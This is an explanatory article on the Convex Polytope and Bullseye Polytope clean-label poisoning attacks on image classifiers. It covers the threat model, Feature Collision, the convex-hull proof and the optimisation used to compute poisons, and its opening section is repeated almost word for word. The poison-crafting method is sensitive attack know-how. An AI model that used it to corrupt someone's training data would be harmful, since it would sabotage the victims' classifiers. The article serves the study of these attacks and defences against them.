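# Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope: data poisoning that transfers to unseen neural networks

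## What is the attacker trying to do, and why is an unknown network an obstacle?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker slips altered examples into the data that somebody else will use to train a model. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope are two such attacks on image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "frog" and "ship". Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced Convex Polytope in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) presented the second attack as a faster successor in *Bullseye Polytope*. Both attacks make a network put one chosen picture into the wrong class, and they target networks that the attacker has never seen.

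Such attacks are possible because people gather training images from the web. Open Images, a widely used dataset, holds about 9 million web samples, and Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that proper vetting is often infeasible at that scale. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million web images, by buying expired domain names that the dataset still indexed. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite that finding in *SAGE* as the reason to take poisoning seriously, and they still test their new defence against Bullseye Polytope, among other attacks.

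### One frog, five ships

The victim is whoever collects the pictures and trains the classifier. The attacker picks one picture, the *target*, that the victim's system will classify after training. In the main experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the target is a photograph of a frog, so frog is its *true class*. The attacker wants the trained network to classify it as a ship, so ship is the *poison class*. The attacker never alters the target, and the training set never includes it.

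The attacker adds a small perturbation to a few photographs of ships. Each clean photograph is called a *base image*, and its altered version is a *poison*. No pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount, the *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues allowed 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 of the usual 255 brightness steps, and put five poisons into a set of 500 images. A budget that large can leave visible traces. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made Convex Polytope poisons at this setting, one aeroplane picture came out extremely noisy.

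Every poison carries its correct label. A person would still label the altered image of a ship "ship". This is called a *clean-label* attack, and it requires no influence over the labelling. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) suggests leaving poisons on the web until a scraping program collects them. It also gives the example of a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's messages. The retailer cannot edit those messages, but can add to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation.

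The attack succeeds only if the trained network assigns the target to the poison class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this is a stricter test than misclassification. If the poison class is not "truck", a frog classified as a truck counts as a failure. The *success rate* is the share of trials in which the target gets the poison class. The attack should also leave the rest of the classifier's behaviour unchanged. In a dogs-versus-fish test by Shafahi and colleagues, poisoning lowered accuracy from 99.5% by 0.2 points on average and 0.4 at worst, so a victim who watches overall accuracy would see almost no change.

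These poisoning attacks differ from *adversarial examples*, in which the attacker alters the test picture so that a trained network misclassifies it. A *backdoor* attack also requires altering the test picture, by adding a trigger pattern. Neither works where the attacker can't do this, such as at a staffed security desk with a face-recognition camera, where people can't wear strange accessories. Poisoning can still work there, at least in principle, because all the tampering happens before training.

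### Features, and three ways to train on them

Both polytope attacks exploit the two-part structure of an image classifier. Most of the layers form a *feature extractor*, written $\phi$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called the feature vector $\phi(x)$. In InceptionV3, the network in the dogs-versus-fish test, this vector has 2,048 numbers. A *linear classifier* then computes a score $w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c$ for each class $c$, where $w_c$ is a weight vector and $b_c$ an offset, and outputs the class with the highest score. With two classes, this amounts to a flat boundary through feature space, with ship on one side and frog on the other.

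Two pictures that look alike to a person can have feature vectors that are far apart. A small, carefully chosen change to a picture's pixels can move its feature vector a long way without altering what the picture shows.

How much of the network the victim trains on the poisoned data makes a great difference:

- In *linear transfer learning* the victim takes a feature extractor that somebody has already trained on a large dataset, freezes it, and trains only the linear classifier on a smaller set of new images. This is common practice when labelled images are scarce.
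- In *end-to-end fine-tuning* the victim starts from the same kind of pre-trained network but retrains all its layers. The poisons now change the feature extractor as well, and with it the space in which the attacker placed them.
- In *training from scratch* the victim starts from random weights, on data that already contains the poisons. There is no earlier extractor for the attacker to imitate.

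Zhu and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues designed their attacks for the two kinds of transfer, where the poisons are in the small fine-tuning set. However, some of the early tests involved less transfer than the word suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that Feature Collision, which both attacks build on, was tested on a network pre-trained and fine-tuned on the same images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Zhu and colleagues did keep the two sets of images separate, using 4,800 per class for pre-training and 50 of the remaining ones per class for fine-tuning. But both sets came from CIFAR-10 and had the same ten classes, whereas a victim who borrows an extractor usually uses it for a new task.

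### What "unknown" means

A *white-box* attacker has the victim's exact network, including its weights. A *gray-box* attacker knows the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its weights. A *black-box* attacker knows neither. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a gray-box victim has the same architecture as one of the attacker's own networks but different weights, because its training started from a different random seed.

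Definitions of "black-box" vary. In the 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, a black-box attacker can query the model by submitting inputs and reading the answers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes querying as typical. In the Convex Polytope paper, Zhu and colleagues rule out querying and give the attacker no access to the victim's outputs or parameters, which they consider realistic for surveillance systems and autonomous vehicles.

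The attacker does have a training set similar to the victim's, and uses it to train *substitute networks* on which to make the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues assume, more exactly, that the attacker knows the training set of the victim's feature extractor but nothing about the fine-tuning set apart from the poisons in it. That is a lot for a "black-box" attacker to know, so both teams also tried the attack with substitute networks whose training images overlapped only half, or not at all, with the victim's.

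Adversarial examples were already known to transfer from one network to another. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2017) queried a victim network, trained a substitute on its answers, and found that images altered to mislead the substitute also misled the victim. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why transfer is harder for poisoning.

A poisoning attacker leaves the target image unchanged and tries to move the decision boundary so that the target ends up on the other side. That boundary does not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. Its position depends on a later training run, on data the attacker mostly cannot see. An adversarial example, by contrast, needs only a small change to the pixels to cross a boundary that is already fixed.

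The poisons must also work on whatever network the victim uses, and the attacker cannot query that network to test and correct them. Zhu and colleagues warn that poisons that do not depend on one model could, once on the web, compromise several victims at the same time.

The unsettled boundary seems to me the more important difference. Adversarial examples do not always need queries either. NIST lists several papers that built them on a group of networks without querying the victim.

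## What is the attacker trying to do, and why is an unknown network an obstacle?

In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered examples into the data that someone else will use to train a model. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope are poisoning attacks on image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "frog" and "ship". *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Convex Polytope, and *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) presented its attack as a faster successor. Both attacks make a network put one picture chosen by the attacker into the wrong class, and both target networks that the attacker has never seen.

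Such attacks are possible because of how people collect images. The widely used Open Images dataset holds about 9 million samples from the web, and *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that proper vetting is often infeasible at that scale. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million web images, by buying expired domain names that the dataset still indexed. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding as evidence that poisoning is practical, and still includes Bullseye Polytope among the attacks used to test its new defence.

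### One frog, five ships

The victim collects pictures and trains a classifier on them. The attacker picks one picture, the *target*, that the classifier will be given after training. In the main experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the target is a photograph of a frog, so frog is its *true class*. The attacker wants the trained network to classify it as a ship, so ship is the *poison class*. The attacker never alters the target, and the target is not in the training set.

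The attacker alters a few photographs of ships, adding a small perturbation to each clean photograph, or *base image*, to make a *poison*. No pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount, the *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues allowed 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 of the usual 255 brightness steps, and put five poisons into a set of 500 images. Perturbations that large can be visible. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made Convex Polytope poisons at this setting, one aeroplane picture came out extremely noisy.

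Every poison carries its correct label, which is why the attack is called *clean-label*. A person would still label the altered ship "ship", so the attacker needs no influence over the labelling. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) suggests leaving poisons on the web until a scraping program collects them. It also gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's messages. The retailer cannot edit those messages, but can add to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses it.

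The attack succeeds only if the trained network assigns the target to the poison class. This is a stricter test than misclassification, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, because assigning the target to any other wrong class counts as a failure. The *success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. The rest of the classifier's behaviour should stay the same. In a dogs-versus-fish test by Shafahi and colleagues, poisoning lowered accuracy from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points and by 0.4 at worst, so a victim monitoring overall accuracy would see almost no change.

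This kind of poisoning differs from *adversarial examples*, where the attacker alters the test picture so that a trained network misclassifies it. A *backdoor* attack also requires changing the test picture, because the attacker must add a trigger pattern to it. Neither is much use at, say, a staffed security desk with a face-recognition camera, where people can't put on strange accessories first. This kind of poisoning is still possible there because the attacker does all the tampering before training ends.

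### Features, and three ways to train on them

Both polytope attacks exploit the two-part structure of an image classifier. Most of its layers form a *feature extractor*, written $\phi$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called the feature vector $\phi(x)$. In InceptionV3, the network in the dogs-versus-fish test, this vector has 2,048 numbers. The final layer is a *linear classifier* with a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes the score $w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c$ for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. With two classes, such as ship and frog, the classifier divides feature space with a flat boundary and labels an image by which side its feature vector is on.

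Two pictures that look alike to a person can have distant feature vectors, so a pixel change too small to alter what a picture shows can still move its feature vector a long way.

How much of the network the victim trains on the poisoned data makes a great difference:

- In *linear transfer learning* the victim takes a feature extractor that somebody has already trained on a large dataset, freezes it, and trains only the linear classifier on a smaller set of new images. This is common practice when labelled images are scarce.
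- In *end-to-end fine-tuning* the victim starts from the same kind of pre-trained network but retrains all its layers. The poisons now change the feature extractor as well, and with it the space in which the attacker placed them.
- In *training from scratch* the victim starts from random weights, on data that already contains the poisons. There is no earlier extractor for the attacker to imitate.

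Zhu and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues designed their attacks for the two kinds of transfer learning, where the poisons sit in the small fine-tuning set. Some of the early tests were weak tests of transfer learning, however. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that Feature Collision, the earlier attack that both build on, was tested on a network pre-trained and fine-tuned on the same images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Zhu and colleagues did use separate images, with 4,800 per class for pre-training and 50 others per class for fine-tuning. But both sets covered the same ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas a victim who borrows an extractor usually has a new task for it.

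### What "unknown" means

A *white-box* attacker has the victim's exact network, including its weights. A *gray-box* attacker knows only its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. A *black-box* attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a gray-box victim has the same architecture as one of the attacker's own networks but different weights, because it was trained from a different random seed.

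Definitions of "black-box" vary. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards agency, lets a black-box attacker query the model, that is, submit inputs and read the answers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes querying as typical. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced Convex Polytope, rule it out. Their attacker has no access to the victim's outputs or parameters, which they consider realistic for surveillance systems and autonomous vehicles.

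The attacker does have a training set similar to the victim's, and uses it to train *substitute networks* on which to make the poisons. More exactly, Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training set of the victim's feature extractor but nothing about the fine-tuning set apart from the poisons in it. Because that is a lot of knowledge for a "black-box" attacker, both teams also tried substitute networks whose training images only half overlapped, or did not overlap at all, with the victim's.

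Adversarial examples were already known to transfer from one network to another. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2017) had queried a victim network, trained a substitute on its outputs, and used the substitute to make images that misled the victim. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why poisoning is harder to transfer.

A poisoning attack leaves the target unchanged and tries to move the decision boundary. That boundary does not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons, and its position will depend on a future training run that uses data the attacker mostly cannot see. An adversarial example, by contrast, only has to cross a boundary that is already fixed, so a small change to the pixels is enough.

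The poisoner also cannot query the victim's network, so the poisons must work on whatever network the victim uses, with no chance to test and correct them. Zhu and colleagues warn that poisons that do not depend on one model could, once on the web, compromise several victims at the same time.

The unsettled boundary is the more important of the two differences, because adversarial examples do not always need queries either. NIST lists several papers that built them using a group of networks, without querying the victim.

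### Feature Collision

Shafahi and colleagues took on the easiest case, a victim whose frozen extractor the attacker knows exactly. Their method, *Feature Collision*, produces a picture that looks like a ship and has the feature vector of the frog. From a base image $x_b$ and a target $x_t$ it computes the poison

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - x_b\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the feature vectors of the poison and the target, so making it small puts the poison close to the target in feature space. The second term is the squared pixel distance between the poison and the base image, and making it small keeps the picture recognisable as a ship. The number $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

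The computation starts from the base image and repeats two steps. The first is a gradient step of size $\lambda$ on the pixels, which reduces the feature distance and gives an image $\hat{x}$. The second moves $\hat{x}$ back towards the base image by taking the weighted average $(\hat{x} + \lambda\beta x_b)/(1 + \lambda\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the result closer to the base image. In the dogs-versus-fish test, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or once the two feature vectors were less than 3 units apart, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images. A variant drops the averaging and instead clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of the base image after each gradient step. Both polytope attacks use this limit.

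A network trained on clean data would classify the finished poison as a frog because it sits among the frogs in feature space, but its label is "ship". If the victim trains the linear classifier until it fits every training image, the boundary must move to put the poison on the ship side. The target lies right beside the poison, and nothing in the training set keeps it on the frog side. Zhu and colleagues state that if the poison is closer to the target than to the boundary, the target gets the poison's class.

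The attack depends on the classifier fitting the poison. In the dogs-versus-fish test it was certain to, because with 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, some boundary fitted them all. The poison turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average. One poison was enough in each of the 1,099 trials, which all had different targets. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% elsewhere, because their classifier had more weights than training images. Zhu and colleagues assume that the victim overfits, arguing that accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training error has levelled off.

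The attack depends just as much on the feature extractor staying frozen. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network on data with a single poison, the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's feature vector moved back to its own class, while the target's stayed where it was.

### Why a collision does not carry over

A poison that collides with the target under one feature extractor $\phi$ may not collide with it under the victim's. In a toy example with two-pixel images, network A's only feature is the sum of the pixels, and network B's is the first pixel minus the second. The target is (0.6, 0.4), the base image is (0.2, 0.6), and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. An attacker who has only network A raises both pixels of the base image by 0.1 to get the poison (0.3, 0.7). In A, the poison and target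 both have the feature 1.0. In B, the target's feature is 0.2, but the poison's is −0.4, the same as the base image's.

Zhu and colleagues argue that real feature spaces must differ as well. A given set of features has one best linear classifier, so two networks with the same features would have the same accuracy, but in practice accuracies differ. The size of the difference between the spaces doesn't follow from this argument. The attacker has some reason for hope, because Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2017) found that networks with the same training data share directions in which a moderate perturbation misleads them all. This is why the attacker needs a training set like the victim's.

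The obvious remedy is to collide in many networks at once and hope that the victim's resembles them. With $m$ substitute networks and $k$ poisons, the ensemble version of Feature Collision minimises

$$L_{FC} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)}) - \phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

within the perturbation budget. The denominator is there because networks produce feature vectors of different lengths. Suppose the poison misses the target by a tenth of the target's length in two networks, and that length is 10 in one and 100 in the other. The raw squared distances are 1 and 100, and the optimiser would work almost entirely on the larger. After division both are 0.01.

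Even so, the victim's network is still one the optimiser never saw, and in the tests of Zhu and colleagues the ensemble version never succeeded more than half the time against any victim. Adding more substitutes soon becomes impractical and makes the poisons easier to spot. A collision in one network requires hundreds or thousands of feature values to match, and each further network adds its own. In the toy case, the only picture that collides with the target in both A and B is the target itself, (0.6, 0.4), because the pixels must sum to 1.0 and differ by 0.2. Real images leave more freedom, but each added network still pushes the poison towards looking like the target. When Zhu and colleagues made ensemble poisons from pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one of the hooks and almost a whole fish in another, which a human labeller would notice.

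## Why does surrounding the target with poisons change its label?

Feature Collision constrains each poison more than the attack requires. The attacker only needs the victim's classifier to label the frog a ship, wherever the poison ships sit in feature space. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for the exact condition on a set of poisons that guarantees this label. They found that the poisons can be well away from the frog, as long as they surround it.

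The poisons surround the target when its feature vector $t = \phi(x_t)$ lies in the *convex hull* of the poisons' feature vectors $p_1, \dots, p_k$. The convex hull, also called the polytope, is the set of all *convex combinations* of these vectors. A convex combination is a weighted average $c_1 p_1 + \dots + c_k p_k$ whose weights, called *coefficients*, are nonnegative and sum to one. For two poisons the hull is the line segment between them, for three it is a filled triangle, and for four it is a solid pyramid with triangular faces.

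Proposition 1 of the Convex Polytope paper is that two statements are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".
2. The target's feature vector $t$ lies in the convex hull of $p_1, \dots, p_k$.

### The proof

Start with a target inside the hull, so that $t = c_1 p_1 + \dots + c_k p_k$. A linear classifier labels a feature vector $z$ "ship" when the ship score beats the score of every other class. Against "frog", the ship's lead is

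$$s(z) = (w_{ship} - w_{frog}) \cdot z + (b_{ship} - b_{frog}).$$

By assumption, every poison has a positive lead. The target is a weighted average of the poisons, and its lead is the same weighted average of their leads, $s(t) = c_1 s(p_1) + \dots + c_k s(p_k)$, because the weights sum to one and so leave the offset unchanged. An average of positive numbers is positive, so the ship score is higher than the frog score at the target too. The same argument applies to each of the other classes. Geometrically, the points with a positive lead over one class fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a ten-class problem, the region labeled "ship" is the overlap of nine half-spaces. This region contains the segment between any two of its points, and therefore the whole hull of the poisons.

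For the other direction, suppose $t$ lies outside the hull. The proof builds a linear classifier that labels every poison "ship" and the target "frog".

- Let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to $t$. The distance $r = \|u - t\|$ is greater than zero, because $t$ is outside. This distance is the *residual*.
- Draw the flat surface through $u$ at right angles to the line from $t$ to $u$. No poison can lie on the target's side of it. If one did, a short step from $u$ towards that poison would lead closer to $t$, and the step would stay inside the hull. But $u$ is already the nearest point.
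- Slide the surface back to the midpoint between $u$ and $t$. Every poison is now at least $r/2$ beyond it, and the target is $r/2$ in front of it. Label the far side "ship" and the near side "frog".

Zhu and colleagues leave the surface at $u$, which creates a small gap in their version. Since $u$ is an average of poisons, at least one poison lies exactly on the surface, where the two classes tie. Moving the surface to the midpoint fixes this. If there are more than two classes, the others can be given offsets low enough that they never win.

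The second half of the result guarantees only that, for a target outside the hull, some classifier gets both the poisons and the target right. The victim's classifier may be a different one, because it must also fit the clean images, and training picks one of the boundaries that do.

A target outside the hull can still be very vulnerable. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting where one linear rule labels every example correctly, including the poisons and the target. By Proposition 1, such a target never lies in the hull of poisons from the other class. One learner the paper considers is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. Even with a wide gap between the classes and only one poison, the number of training examples it needs before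 most targets are safe grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The attacker in this setting knows the victim's training set and has no limit on how much it can change the pixels, so the result does not carry over directly to pictures of ships. It does show that an attack can succeed when the target is outside the hull, although success is guaranteed only when the target is inside it.

### An example in the plane

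Suppose a feature extractor has only two features and the target is at (0, 0). An attacker who aims for a collision has two poisons and can move both only as far as (0.5, 0). A classifier that labels a point "ship" when its first feature exceeds 0.25 labels both poisons correctly but still labels the target "frog", so the attack fails against it.

Now put the poisons at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), six times as far away. Suppose a linear classifier's lead for "ship" at a point $(x, y)$ is $ax + dy + b$. To label both poisons "ship", it must have $3a + b > 0$ and $-3a + b > 0$. Adding these gives $2b > 0$. The lead at the target, (0, 0), is $b$, so the classifier must label the target "ship" as well.

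The guarantee also holds if the target moves along the segment between the poisons. At (2, 0), its coefficients are 1/6 and 5/6, and it still gets the poisons' label. But a smaller move off the segment can break the guarantee. Suppose a new extractor puts the target at (0, 0.4) and leaves the poisons where they were. A classifier that labels everything with a second feature below 0.2 "ship" then labels both poisons "ship" and gives the target its correct label.

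The target can also lie in the convex hull of clean images. Suppose the target is still at (0, 0) and we add two clean frogs at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The collision poisons at (0.5, 0) are the closest training points to the target, but any linear classifier that labels both frogs correctly must also label the target a frog, because it lies halfway between them. Zhu and colleagues illustrate a similar failure with a support vector machine in a two-dimensional drawing, where the collision poisons are also the closest training points to the target. If the poisons are instead at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the segment between these ship-labeled points crosses the segment between the frogs at the target. No straight line separates the frogs from the poisons, so the classifier must get at least one of the four points wrong, and the target's label depends on which.

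### A looser demand on the pixels

The hull condition is also much easier to meet than a collision. In a network with 512 features, five colliding poisons have to match the target in 5 × 512 = 2,560 values. Under the hull condition, only their weighted average has to match, in 512 values, and the attacker can also choose the weights. One poison can overshoot the target in some feature if another falls short. Han and colleagues likewise describe Bullseye Polytope as relaxing the collision constraint.

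The toy networks A (the sum of the two pixels) and B (the first pixel minus the second) illustrate the difference, with the target again at (0.6, 0.4). Suppose the attacker starts with two unaltered ships, (0.2, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5). In A their features are 0.8 and 1.4, and the target's is 1.0. In B they are −0.4 and 0.4, and the target's is 0.2. The target's feature lies between the ships' features in both networks, so the target is in the hull in both before the attacker changes any pixels. It is a third of the way from the first ship to the second in A and three quarters of the way in B, but the coefficients need not agree from one network to another.

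This is much easier with a single feature than in practice. Real extractors have hundreds of features, and the attacker has to find suitable perturbations by optimising over the pixels and the coefficients.

### The two premises

The guarantee holds only if the victim's classifier labels the poisons as ships. To meet this condition, Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made their test victims overfit. But Aghakhani and colleagues found that in most of the failed attacks they examined, the victim's classifier had labelled a few of the poisons as frogs. Proposition 1 then applies only to the poisons that kept the ship label, and their hull is smaller. In the example in the plane, losing one poison shrinks the hull from a segment to a point.

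The target must also lie in the hull in the *victim's* feature space. In their conference abstract, Zhu and colleagues say the guarantee holds when its requirement is "perfectly satisfied". Aghakhani and colleagues note that poisons surrounding the target in the substitute networks will not necessarily surround it in the victim's network.

With five poisons, the target is almost certain to fall outside their convex hull in an unseen network, because the hull has so few dimensions. Two points span a line, three span a plane, and five span at most four dimensions. ResNet-18, one of the victim architectures in both papers, has a 512-dimensional feature space, so the hull has no thickness in at least 508 directions. Almost any shift of the target relative to the poisons moves it out of the hull.

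Three poisons in the plane, at (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (0, 2), form a triangle whose interior contains both (0, 0) and (0, 0.4), so the move that broke the guarantee for two poisons doesn't break it here. To get a hull with an interior in 512 dimensions, the attacker would need at least 513 poisons, more than the 500 images in the victim's whole fine-tuning set.

Even a very large number of points would probably not surround the target unless they were placed deliberately. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often a test image falls in the convex hull of an entire training set. They computed the 512 features of a pre-trained ResNet-18 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and kept a random subset of the features. With 10 features, 92% of the test images fell in the hull. With 20 features it was 21%, and with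 30 it was 0%. They also cite a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi for points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. It implies that a new point is likely to fall in the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points, which is roughly $10^{74}$ for $d = 512$.

Those images were not specially arranged, whereas an attacker deliberately places the poisons around the target. The numbers therefore indicate that if an unfamiliar extractor scrambles the attacker's arrangement, nothing exact is left of it.

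Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the broader conclusion. Using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, Bonnasse-Gahot found that a trained network's features occupy a space of few dimensions, and that most test images lie in the hull of the training set in that space. This does not restore the guarantee, because the victim's linear classifier works on the original features, not the compressed ones. A more useful finding for the attacker is that measures of how close a test image is to the training set predicted accuracy better than whether the image lay in the hull.

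### Near the hull

The target will usually be near the hull and not in it, so Zhu and colleagues need a second argument. Suppose that, for a given victim network, the attack succeeds whenever the residual is below some distance $\rho$. They do not give $\rho$ a value, but we can get one from the geometry of the proof. If all the poisons are on the ship side of the decision boundary, let $\rho$ be the distance from the boundary to the nearest poison. The point $u$ of the hull nearest to the target is a weighted average of poisons, so it is also at least $\rho$ from the boundary. If the target is less than $\rho$ from $u$, it must be on the ship side too, and the classifier labels it "ship".

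The size of $\rho$ depends heavily on the victim's clean images. Suppose the poisons are again at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the target is at (0, 0.4), and the victim trains a support vector machine. If the nearest clean frog is at (0, 2), the boundary runs halfway between it and the poisons, at height 1. Then $\rho$ is 1, the residual of 0.4 is well below it, and the attack succeeds. If the nearest clean frog is instead at (0, 0.6), the boundary runs at height 0.3, below the target, which is still classified as a frog. Aghakhani and colleagues likewise report that the main cause of failure is clean frogs in the fine-tuning set that lie very close to the target.

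Zhu and colleagues then compare the regions where the target can lie and the attack still works. For Feature Collision, they use the ball of radius $\rho$ around the poison nearest to the target. For Convex Polytope, they use the $\rho$-expansion of the hull, which is the set of all points within $\rho$ of the hull. The expansion contains the ball, since each poison belongs to the hull, and has a larger volume. For example, in the plane, with $\rho = 0.5$ and two poisons 6 apart, the ball is a disc of area about 0.79, while the expansion is a band with rounded ends and an area of about 6.79, more than eight times as large. By this argument, a target whose position shifts slightly in the victim's network is more likely to stay in the region where the attack works if the attacker uses Convex Polytope.

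The comparison makes Convex Polytope look better than it is, for two reasons. Five colliding poisons also have a convex hull, and the classifier treats it the same way, although it is small because all five are close to the target. Also, $\rho$ may differ between the two attacks, since poisons in different places lead the victim to learn a different boundary.

The larger difficulty is that volume is a poor guide in many dimensions. With the same segment and the same $\rho$ in 512 dimensions, the expansion has about 109 times the volume of the ball, but a ball with a radius less than 1% larger would have the same volume. This is again because the hull is thin. If a new extractor shifts the target relative to five poisons in a random direction, on average only 4/512 of the squared length of the shift lies in the dimensions that the hull spans. The hull can absorb at most that part, so the residual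 is at least 99.6% as long as the shift.

Shifts between networks trained on similar images are unlikely to be random, and the hull absorbs more of a shift that runs along the directions in which the poisons differ. The size of this gain has to be measured. If it is small, the polytope's advantage is mostly that its looser condition lets the attacker reach a smaller residual with the same pixel perturbation budget.

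## How are Convex Polytope poisons computed?

Like the ensemble version of Feature Collision, Convex Polytope works on several substitute networks at once, but it minimises the residual in each. For substitute network $i$, write $t^{(i)}$ for the target's feature vector, $p_j^{(i)}$ for the feature vector of poison $j$, and $u^{(i)} = c_1^{(i)} p_1^{(i)} + \dots + c_k^{(i)} p_k^{(i)}$ for the weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors. With $m$ networks and $k$ poisons, Zhu and colleagues minimise

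$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\| t^{(i)} - u^{(i)} \|^2}{\| t^{(i)} \|^2} .$$

The coefficients in each network must be non-negative and sum to one, and every poison must satisfy $\|x_p^{(j)} - x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$.

The attacker has to choose the coefficients and the poisons' pixel values. In the main linear transfer test, Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute networks and five poisons. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so this meant choosing 90 coefficients and 15,360 pixel values.

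### The parts of the objective

With the best coefficients, each numerator is the squared distance from the target to the hull in one network's feature space, so the term is zero when the target is in the hull.

The coefficients must be non-negative and sum to one, which keeps the average inside the hull. The set of all coefficient lists that meet these conditions is called the *probability simplex*, because lists of probabilities meet them too. If negative coefficients were allowed, the objective could reach zero for a target that the poisons don't surround. In the toy network A, for example, the two ships have features 0.8 and 1.4. The coefficients −1 and 2 sum to one but give a weighted average of 2.0. This is outside the segment between the ships, so Proposition 1 gives no guarantee for a target with feature 2.0.

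As in the ensemble version of Feature Collision, the denominator stops networks with long feature vectors from dominating the sum.

The last condition is the perturbation budget. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ means the largest absolute entry, so the condition limits how much each pixel value can change but not how many can change.

The superscript on $c_j^{(i)}$ gives each network its own coefficients. In the toy example, the two unaltered ships need different coefficients in networks A and B. With separate coefficients, both residuals are zero before the attacker changes any pixels. If both networks had to share one weight for the second ship, the best choice under the objective would be about 0.74. The target would then differ from the weighted average by 24% of its length in A and 4% in B, and the attacker would have to use some of the perturbation budget to close the gap.

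### Three steps, repeated

Finding everything at once is hard. The feature extractors are complicated non-linear functions of the pixels, and the coefficients must stay on the simplex. However, once the poisons are held fixed, their feature vectors are just numbers, and finding the coefficients becomes a least-squares problem with one lowest value and no false minima. Zhu and colleagues therefore alternate between the two sets of unknowns. They start from the clean base images and repeat three steps:

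1. Hold the poisons fixed and find the best coefficients for each network.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed and take one gradient step on the pixels of the poisons.
3. Clip every pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the base image.

Step 1 splits into one small problem per network, since no coefficient appears in more than one term of the sum. We can ignore the denominator because it doesn't depend on the coefficients. For one network, let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the poisons' feature vectors, $c$ the vector of coefficients and $t$ the target's feature vector. The problem is to minimise $\frac{1}{2}\|Ac - t\|^2$ over $c$ in the simplex.

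Zhu and colleagues solve it by *forward-backward splitting*, which Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014), in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*, review as a simple method for problems with constraints. The forward half is an ordinary gradient step that ignores the constraint,

$$\hat{c} = c - \alpha A^\top (Ac - t), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\|A^\top A\|}.$$

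For a constraint like this one, the backward half replaces $\hat{c}$ with the nearest point that satisfies it. The two halves repeat until the coefficients converge. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the method converges for any constant step size below $2/\|A^\top A\|$, where the norm is the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$. The attack sets the step size to half that limit.

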